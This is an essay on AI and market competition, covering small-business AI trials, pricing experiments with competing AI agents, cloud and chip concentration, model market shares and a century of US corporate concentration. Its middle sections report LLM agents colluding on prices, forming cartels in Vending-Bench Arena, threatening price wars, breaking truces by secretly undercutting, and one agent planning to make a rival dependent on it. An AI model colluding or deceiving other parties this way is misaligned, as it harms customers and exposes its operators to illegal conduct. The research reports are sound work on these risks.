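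AI is more likely to narrow the gap between businesses when it does a whole job for them than when it offers suggestions they have to choose among. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments on a large online retail platform. The largest increase in sales, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, where there had previously been no live help. AI improvements to search and product descriptions raised sales by 2% to 3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Smaller and newer sellers often appeared to gain more, but those estimates were imprecise. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a non-randomized study of a Chinese platform that gave every seller ready-made AI tools, also reports the largest proportional gains among the smallest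 firms.

### Rivals outside the trial

One of the Kenyan owners ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, with several competitors close by, and asked the assistant how to get ahead of them. It suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty programme, involvement in the community and a cleaner kitchen. If every stall followed the same advice, the loyalty programmes would largely cancel each other out, though better food might bring in people who used to eat at home.

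None of these trials can measure how much of a firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. Suppose ten stalls each sell 100 meals a day, and five of them get an AI that helps each one take 15 sales a day from the other five. A trial that compares the two groups would show a 35% advantage (115 meals against 85), although total sales haven't changed. If the control group were in another city, the trial would correctly show a 15% gain but miss the neighbouring stalls' losses, because nobody surveys them. If all ten stalls had the AI, each would sell 100 meals again.

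The second problem is more likely in Kenya, because Otis and colleagues found that effects passing between participants could not explain their results. They also note that few Kenyan businesses used AI at the time of the trial, and that results may change as competitors adopt it. The retail platform study has a similar limitation. Fang and colleagues randomized mostly by shopper within one company, so extra sales may have come at the expense of other retailers, and they note that industry-wide adoption could offset the gains.

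Researchers could measure both effects by randomizing whole towns, giving AI to every stall in some towns, half the stalls in others and none in the rest. Stalls without AI in the mixed towns would show what rivals lose, and the towns where every stall had AI would show how much of the gain remains when no stall has an advantage over the others. This design would need many more businesses than an ordinary trial. A British trial in the AEA RCT Registry, planned for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms, randomizes individual firms. So does *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson 2026), a registered trial of an AI mentor in Kampala. Both can add to the evidence on who gains from AI, but neither can show what happens to a market in which every business has it.

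## Experiments on pricing between competing AI agents

When every food stall beside a terminus uses the same AI adviser, no stall gains an advantage over the others. But the AIs could tacitly collude and stop undercutting one another, which would raise every stall's profits at customers' expense. The gains can then go to a few sellers without any one firm winning the market.

### What two firms gain by not competing

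Suppose two delivery firms serve a valley and each delivery costs them $10. The price customers will pay starts at $130 and falls by $1 for every delivery the two firms offer in a day.

| | Deliveries per firm | Price | Daily profit per firm | Customers' daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war down to cost | 60 | $10 | $0 | $7,200 |
| Cournot competition | 40 | $50 | $1,600 | $3,200 |
| Joint monopoly | 30 | $70 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

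The customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they pay. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply to maximize its own profit, given the other's choice. In a joint monopoly, the two firms restrict supply as a single owner would. Moving from Cournot competition to joint monopoly raises the hauliers' combined profit by $400 a day and reduces their customers' gain by $1,400. Each haulier has half the market in all three cases, so the concentration index stays at 5,000 despite these differences.

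Each haulier is also tempted to cheat. If one raises its deliveries to 45 while the other stays at 30, the price falls to $55 and the cheat earns $2,025, $225 more than before. If the other responds by returning permanently to Cournot competition, the cheat loses $200 on every later day. Cheating then pays only if a dollar tomorrow is worth less than about 53 cents today, and to most firms it is worth nearly a dollar. Collusion is therefore more profitable than cheating as long as each firm expects the other to notice cheating and punish it, but that expectation is hard to build without talking.

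### Simple learning algorithms

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other. Each algorithm keeps a record of how well each price has paid off in each recent state of the market. It usually picks the price with the best record and sometimes tries one at random. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, but their prices rose above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, attribute these sustained high prices to something like a scheme of rewards and punishments, in which the response to a price cut fades over several rounds. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this in the same pricing game by forcing one algorithm to cut its price. In the next round its rival's price fell by 1.3 times as much, and the cut was unprofitable.

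Few businesses could wait for such algorithms to learn. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. When neither algorithm used its rival's prices, a typical pair needed about 600,000 rounds to settle, which would take 68 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairs had settled on competitive prices, so Q-learning's results may not be typical.

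### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its costs, its own sales and profits, and both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and it could communicate with its rival only through prices.

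With costs of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.92. "Competitive" here means that neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone, as in the Cournot case above. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, but how much more depended on a few words in the prompt. When the prompt repeated that profit was the priority, total profits came close to the monopoly level. When it instead mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks.

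Most of the agents' notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them, which suggested a reason for their pricing. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. After two years of progress in AI models, the agents still priced above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, although the firms gained only 43% of the possible extra profit.

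### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

Agents may set high prices because they are colluding or because they are bad at finding the right price. To distinguish between these explanations, Tran and Yu copied running markets, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour with and without the cut. Of nine language models prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level.

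Fish and colleagues found that agents lowered their prices after a rival did, which looks like punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only the current round and so had no reason to punish a rival. Their result weakens this part of the earlier evidence. What agents write is also a poor guide to whether they will retaliate. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

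Tran and Yu also trained small models by rewarding them for profit. Some trained against an opponent that copied their last price, and others against an opponent that kept undercutting them. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could settle on prices of twice their costs and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But in pairs trained against the copier, neither firm reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. In some pairs trained against the undercutter, the rival matched the cut, so the cut lost money. Only four of nine training runs produced such pairs, and even in those, cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

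The difference matters for contestability. Two firms that charge $70 out of habit resemble Neshenko and Ryall's agents, which never learn that they could earn more by supplying more. Any rival that experiments can break that arrangement. But if each firm responds to the other's price cuts, firms that experiment learn only to leave the price alone.

### Agents that choose how much to produce

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (January 2026), Deshpande and Jacobson had GPT-4 agents decide each round how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. The agents saw total production, the market price and their own results, but not the equations behind them. Against a program that always made the Cournot choice, or one that always made its best response to the previous round, GPT-4 ended up at the Cournot outcome in every run.

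Two GPT-4 agents produced much less when they competed against each other, sometimes only half the Cournot quantity. Over nine runs of 300 rounds, prices ranged from about 10% above the Cournot price to roughly double it. Deshpande and Jacobson call this deliberate, because the agents invested nearly the right amount and any two firms that switched to best responses would have reached the Cournot outcome within a few rounds. That shows a better choice was available, but not that the agents found it and rejected it. A forced deviation like Tran and Yu's would be a stronger test.

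With five firms holding 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the market, average prices were 12% to 32% above the Cournot level. The four larger firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than its Cournot quantity and sometimes more than doubled its profit. Collusion can therefore protect small firms that would struggle under intense competition. When agents sold several products, however, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that they divided the products among themselves, which can leave customers with one main seller for each.

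Deshpande and Jacobson then simulated regulation by replacing the largest firm's AI with a program that always made its best response to the previous round. Prices fell towards the Cournot level, and came very close to it when the two largest firms, with 60% of the market, both used the program. They ran each version only three times, and the program used the market's true profit equation, which a regulator would not know.

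A better planner might also exploit a rival that follows such a rule. If one of the two hauliers always makes its best response, the planner can commit to 60 deliveries a day. The rival then offers 30, the price falls to $40, and the planner earns $1,800, as much as its share of the profit from a joint monopoly. Customers benefit from the lower price, but the planner now has two-thirds of the market. GPT-4 did not find this kind of strategy.

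### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Because they can propose agreements outright, their collusion is often explicit price fixing rather than tacit. Futurism reported early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In one case it accepted a proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut an agreed price, the kind of punishment that keeps a cartel together. It lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. One of its mistakes was pricing Coke far above its competitors' price and keeping it there after sales had stopped.

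In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five Arena runs with three models. Claude Fable 5 was the only one to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. In separate in-house simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which explains some but not all of the difference.

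Agents broke more promises in the next round, in July. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one of Sol's broken truces. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

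Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, so undercutting rivals by a cent can be very profitable. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day. If three agents split those sales at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50, but an agent that sells all 90 at $2.14 makes $57.60. If a price war then eliminated everyone's profit, the gain would be gone in two days. Cheating is more profitable when the other agents are slow to find out. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals.

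Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, offering competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had earlier planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could influence that competitor's retail prices. Such a scheme is closer to foreclosure than to a cartel of equals, because one seller would control its rival's stock and prices. Of all the conduct in Arena, it comes closest to a way for one agent to take the whole market.

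It did not win the July round for Opus 5. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5's $11,182 is its score from the solo test, though TechRepublic presents it as the result of this competition.

### Information, numbers and enforcement

The information an agent receives can matter more than the model it runs on. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language models given every past price, including their rival's, kept prices high even though the cheapest seller won every customer. Other agents received only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, and their prices fell close to cost. Across variations on a similar market, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history made the biggest differences, although individual runs varied widely.

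An agent that is good at undercutting can also take most of the profit when it competes with older software. The agents that saw only summaries earned about 71% of all profit against four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 rounds, mainly by adapting faster and charging less. If only one firm in an industry has such an agent, prices could therefore fall while that firm's lead grows. High prices across the industry become more likely once the other firms have similar agents.

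*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and type of sellers, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
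| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A large and a smaller version of the model | 21% |

Five sellers came close to full competition, though incentives alone don't explain why. In the hauliers' market, collusion among five firms is worthwhile if a dollar tomorrow is worth at least 64 cents today, and among ten firms if it is worth at least 75 cents. Most firms easily meet both conditions. The five agents seem to have had more trouble settling on a common price, which also took longer with three sellers than with two. Customers did not benefit when the models differed in size, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Deshpande and Jacobson's five GPT-4 agents did keep prices up, so having five sellers does not prevent collusion in every kind of market.

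Prompts have uneven effects on pricing. Keppo and colleagues found that two agents with short-term goals priced competitively, and that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was better than later profit, the average price hardly changed. They also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion. It said no, but a merchant who believed that answer could still end up with prices near the monopoly level.

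The Arena prompt quoted on a reference page titled *Andon Labs* threatens underperforming agents with shutdown. A deal that makes every agent equally richer doesn't improve any agent's rank, so agents have a reason to cheat that is weaker for ordinary companies, which mostly care about their own profit. Arena may therefore make price agreements look more fragile than they would be between real firms.

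The lack of enforcement has the opposite effect. Agents in the July round could complain to management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. Opus 4.8 once turned down a price agreement because it was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks fear of consequences explained such refusals better than ethics. Real fines might therefore deter some agents, but they might also push agents towards tacit collusion, which leaves no emails as evidence.

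### Pricing software in real markets

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) considers the objection that small, closed simulations overstate the danger of collusion, since real firms face new competitors, sudden changes and incomplete information. It replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion on the assumption that people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents may not find it hard. This is a good reason to worry about the law, but it doesn't show how often AI agents collude in real markets.

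Most field evidence comes from older software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found, according to Keppo and colleagues, that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted them. This fits the experiments quite well, because drivers usually have only a few stations to choose from and collusion tends to weaken when sellers use different methods. The finding doesn't show whether the software was punishing rivals' price cuts or had merely stopped cutting prices itself.

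Adams and colleagues, whose work Fish and colleagues cite, found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Collusion is one possible explanation. Another is that the software helps a firm charge each customer closer to the most they would pay, which requires no cooperation from rivals. The adopters' market power may also have already been growing.

Language-model pricing is too new for a comparable study. Delta already uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, and an airline route with two or three carriers resembles the market in Fish and colleagues' experiments more than a street of food stalls does. If competing sellers rent their pricing agents from the same few developers, more local markets will meet the condition that Assad and colleagues identified, and fewer will have the mix of algorithms that kept prices down in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

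## What market data show about AI suppliers and the firms that use AI

Competing sellers are more likely to use the same pricing agent if only a few companies supply AI. Dozens of companies now make language models, but far fewer supply the computing behind them. Three companies receive most of the world's spending on cloud computing, and one designs most of the specialised AI chips.

### Chips and cloud computing

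The OECD brief puts Nvidia's 2023 share of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, at 90%. Good newer figures are scarce. The European think tank cep gives Nvidia "up to 92%" of the market for AI processors, but it cites an article about add-in graphics cards in early 2025, many of which go into gaming computers. Neither figure includes the AI chips that Google designs for itself. Even if Nvidia's share were only 75%, it alone would add 5,625 points to the concentration index, about three times the level at which the US Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated.

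Data on cloud computing are better because the market research firm Synergy publishes market shares every quarter. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the latest figures.

| | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 48% |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 103% |
| Whole market | | | 55% |

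Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three leaders' combined share of spending at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Their share is now back at 61%. The market grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion over those three years, so the AI boom has made all three much bigger without raising their joint share. The OECD brief gives the three major providers 74% in 2023, presumably because it defines the market differently, so the difference between that figure and this year's 61% probably doesn't reflect a real fall.

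The shares that Haranas lists imply a concentration index of about 1,360, which indicates an only moderately concentrated market. The AI developers SpaceX, which bought xAI this year, and Anthropic have also entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2% of the market respectively. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and predicts consolidation.

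Newcomers have to compete with firms that have very large budgets. The OECD brief reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and it cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a July article in Fortune reporting that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion this year and still expected to run short of capacity. Such a shortage could prevent the price war that threatens Gahntz's Brent Crude market.

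### Entry and prices among model developers

The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453, according to the OECD brief. The number of developers offering the best quality available at one or more price levels has risen from two to eight in three years.

Most of the new AI developers give away their models' weights. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can buy access to most companies' models. The number of developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 at the start of 2025 to 85 by December, but the number with closed models hardly changed. The increase is therefore weak evidence that more companies could afford to build the next frontier model, but better evidence that customers have alternatives.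 The number of companies that run models for customers, mostly open-weight ones, rose from 27 to 90 that year, and more than 20 of them sometimes offer the same model.

Prices fell quickly over the same period. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates a faster fall on OpenRouter, of 71% a year. It also finds that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release new models that do more for each dollar, and buyers switch to them.

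The prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year because Google and DeepSeek each raised the promotional price of a popular model once customers had adopted it. Critics of tipping markets worry about the same pattern on a larger scale, although in this market cheaper rivals kept arriving.

These prices are per token, the small piece of text that model developers charge for, and a firm's bill can rise even as the token price falls. According to the OECD brief, agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price halves and an agent uses ten times as many tokens as a chatbot, the task costs five times as much.

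### Why market shares are hard to measure

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) considers four ways to measure a developer's market share. Data that cover the whole market are hard to get, and the four measures count different things, so they cannot simply be combined.

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Open-weight models that firms run on their own machines |
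| Tokens | Differences in what each token costs and what it is worth to the buyer |
| Downloads | Closed models, and how much anyone uses a copy after downloading it |
| Web traffic | Models that work inside other companies' software |

Measuring market share by tokens or by spending can lead to opposite conclusions about which AI suppliers dominate. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But in 2025 a million tokens cost an average of $1.86 from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one. If those prices still applied and open models handled all the remaining traffic, the four laboratories would have 71% of the spending. Total use of their models also kept rising. *State of AI* (2026)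 describes a similar split on OpenRouter, with closed models doing the high-value work and open models doing large volumes of cheaper work.

OpenRouter also accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they switch far more readily than a bank with a negotiated contract would.

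Figures for large companies show a different pattern. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) repeats these estimates of enterprise spending on language models from other publications:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |
| Their contribution to the concentration index | 2,693 | 2,770 |

OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years, and a company that had started with 12% took first place. By that standard the market is very contestable, but it ended at least as concentrated as it began because the three leaders together took share from everyone else.

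Rapid market growth can explain why shares moved so much even though, according to the same paper, only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in the past year. Suppose a supplier has $50 million of a $100 million market and keeps every customer. If its sales grow to $81 million while the market triples, its share falls to 27%, even though newcomers have won only new spending and taken none of its customers. Once growth slows, newcomers will have to persuade existing customers to leave, and the same loyalty would then protect whichever supplier is ahead.

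Relying on several suppliers would make it easier for a firm to leave any one of them, but few firms do. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which suggests that they were trying out the others.

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes a dashboard instead of a single number, with separate indices for market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. The weight on each index would vary by technology and over time.

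For AI, the conclusion would depend largely on those weights. A competition authority that put most weight on entry, innovation and mobility would find a healthy market for models, while one that put most weight on strategic inputs would worry about Nvidia and the cloud companies' budgets. The dashboard can't show which of them is right, but authorities using it would have to state their priorities.

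### How long leads last

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and the best models were nearly equal. On a leaderboard where users compared answers to their own requests, OpenAI's top model had a 55% chance of beating second-placed Google's and a 58% chance of beating fourth-placed Anthropic's. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

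Several leading AI models still had similar scores in August 2026. Tunguz compared models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Two premium models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 60.5 points, and two mid-priced ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, averaged 58. The gap may be larger on long plans, where small differences in the failure rate per step add up. Such scores also leave out any models that developers keep for their own use.

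Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier model on OpenRouter lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took a smaller part. Dollar revenue fell less sharply because the market grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year. Among models still on sale after a year, the median earned 8% less than at the start.

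How quickly a frontier model loses share depends on the type of work. Its share of programming halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play took about seven months to halve and its share of translation did not decline. Capability also mattered most to buyers in programming, where an agent fails if its model does. A lead may therefore be most valuable in long, difficult agent work, but also disappear soonest there.

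Buyers' choices in the same data give a rough estimate of about 3 for the exponent in the contest formula, when a model's ability is measured by its score on a combined index of benchmarks. At equal prices, a model that scores 10% higher than its rivals would then get 57% of the business against one rival and 13% against nine, compared with 50% and 10% under an equal split. Those shares are far from winner-take-all, but a model with twice its rivals' score would get 89% against one rival and 47% against nine. Market concentration therefore depends on whether leads stay small.

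A developer's market position can also outlast its individual models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor. Demirer and colleagues found that new Sonnet models mostly took business from older Sonnets and had little effect on other developers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses about 40% to 50% of its value each year, while a single model loses 96%. Even so, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

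### Whether AI research could lengthen leads

Past leads are a poor guide if laboratories' own models now speed up their research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on one part of that research, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The test used eight AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

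Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each run also cost about a thirtieth as much. Among frontier models, this efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the trend holds, a laboratory whose private model is three months ahead of its rivals' could learn about as much from one hour of experiments as they learn from two. That would be a large increase in *r*, the leader's reinvestment advantage. But the quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, a three-month lead would mean final results about 15% better. It isn't clear whether a laboratory trying to stay ahead gains more from reaching a given score sooner, which the efficiency figure measures,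 or from ending with a better score.

The problems were also tidier than most real research. In a smaller test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models. The models' efficiency fell by about half, but with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, and most of the best ones combined published methods. Rivals can probably reproduce that kind of progress faster than a secret invention.

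Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so other companies can use it to guide their research too. A leader's AI models give it a research advantage over them only to the extent that its private models are better than the ones on sale. Equal access would not close the gap in resources, and better research judgement would make scarce chips more valuable to whoever already has them. If the same AI makes every experiment twice as productive, a laboratory with 100,000 chips still has ten times the effective computing power of one with 10,000.

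### Control over access

A developer can also give its best model to some customers and withhold it from others. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD brief cites this as an example of how early partnerships with incumbents can raise switching costs and give those companies an undue advantage. The security reason may still be a good one, since attackers could do a lot of damage with a model that can find flaws in software. Any advantage would appear in the chosen companies' costs and sales, so data on AI developers' market shares would not show it.

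Personal agents could also control shops' access to their customers. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released consumer agents since the middle of the year. The companies want people to shop, book holidays and read the news through one assistant. Colville warns that a dominant agent could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour advertisers, and use its data on each person to set the highest price that person will accept.

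Six competing agents might not remove the first of these dangers. Suppose a hotel sells rooms for $100 that cost it $70 to provide, and each traveller uses only one agent. An agent that handles 15% of travellers demands a 20% commission. The hotel agrees, because it would still earn $10 on each of those bookings and would earn nothing from them if it refused. Every other agent can make the same demand, so each has market power over the hotel even though none has a large share of travellers. If travellers checked two agents, the hotel could bargain much harder, because it could offer a lower price through the agent that charges less commission.

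Google, Microsoft and Meta have an early advantage in distribution. Colville counts 29 Google products that Google's assistant can draw on, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 Microsoft products that Microsoft's assistant can draw on. This advantage doesn't guarantee success. Apple controls its own devices but has struggled to make Siri work well, and Microsoft's large share of desktop operating systems has not given it a large share of search. Colville's article accompanies a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The article describes what a dominant agent could do rather than what any agent has done. The products are only a few months old, so there is little data on them yet.

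### Which firms adopt AI

Large firms have so far adopted AI more than small ones. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found this across 15 OECD countries, and differences between industries did not explain it. Firms with educated staff, computing skills and existing digital systems were also more likely to adopt AI, which fits the complementary-assets argument.

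Calvino and colleagues also found that firms using AI tend to be more productive than firms that do not, but this may be because successful firms adopt AI first. Suppose five well-run hauliers have been growing by 8% a year and five badly run ones by 2%. If only the well-run firms adopt AI and it has no effect, the firms with AI will still grow six percentage points faster over the next year. Comparing each firm's growth with its own past growth would show that AI had made no difference. But if a haulier bought AI because it had just won a big contract, that comparison could wrongly credit AI with growth that came from the contract.

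Calligaris and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in the age of AI*, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. This is fairly reassuring, because if stronger firms adopt AI first, such a comparison should be biased towards finding an increase. But older AI mostly made predictions and classified things, so it may be a poor guide to agents that plan. For generative AI, the paper has only descriptive evidence on which firms are exposed to it, which suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

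The results for firms that develop AI are less reassuring. Firms with AI patents raised their markups (the gap between price and cost) faster than other firms, especially in information and communication technology. Industries where a few firms do most of the AI innovation tend to have more concentrated sales. Both findings are correlations, so firms could be using profits from existing market power to fund the research, rather than gaining market power from it. Large incumbents also often buy AI start-ups. The prospect of a sale encourages people to found start-ups, but each purchase may remove a future competitor.

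Large firms that adopt AI early may not stay ahead. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) models an economy in which AI has a fixed cost. Suppose it costs a haulier $100,000 a year and saves $1 per delivery. A firm that makes a million deliveries a year will buy it, but a firm that makes 50,000 will not, so the larger firm can undercut the smaller one. If the cost falls to $10,000, both will buy it, and new small firms can enter with AI from the start. Concentration in the model therefore rises at first and falls once adoption has spread far enough, even when firms can add their own data to the AI.

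The adoption figures from 15 countries fit the first half of that account, but they would look much the same if large firms were going to keep their lead permanently. Repeating the surveys every year would help distinguish the two possibilities. If Firooz and colleagues are right, small firms should start to catch up in adoption before large firms begin to lose market share.

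## What steam, electricity and computing did to industrial concentration

Surveys of AI adoption cover only a few years, but US tax records track the size of companies over a century. For *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitised the tax authority's tables of corporations by size from 1918 to 2018. The largest 1% of corporations by assets held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The largest 1% by sales made 60% of all sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018.

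The timing varied between industries. The table gives the top 1%'s average share of assets in each decade.

| Industry | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services and trade. Explanations that start around 1980, such as the personal computer or a change in competition policy, therefore leave much of the increase unexplained.

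These figures are also far from winner-take-all. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1% was about 58,000 companies.

*Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) found the same trend across ten advanced economies. In the six with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of sales in the 1950s and about 80% in the 2010s. The recent figures range from roughly 73% in Germany to nearly 87% in Switzerland (NBER, *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses*, 2026).

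Employment did not become more concentrated. The 1% of firms with the most employees had about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century. If the top firms have half the workers and half the sales, they sell as much per worker as other firms do. If their share of sales rises to 80% while their share of workers stays the same, they sell four times as much per worker as other firms. This calculation is rough because the firms with the most sales aren't always the ones with the most employees.

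### Fixed costs, automation and market power

The usual explanation for the rise in sales concentration is economies of scale. BFI's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the American study, reports that concentration was higher in industries with high fixed operating costs and rose alongside spending on research and information technology. Industries where concentration rose more also tended to grow faster. Since monopolists usually restrict output, this suggests that many large firms grew by being cheaper or better. But the link between concentration and growth is only a correlation, and a fast-growing industry may attract the investment that makes its leaders large.

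Ma and colleagues suggest that automation explains why the largest firms' share of workers stayed flat, which fixed costs alone don't explain. As machines became cheaper, large firms bought more of them, because they could spread the cost of automating over more output. They then grew without hiring in proportion. In retail and wholesale trade, however, the largest firms gained nearly as much in employment as in sales. Capital per worker rose much less there than in manufacturing, which fits the idea that shops could automate less.

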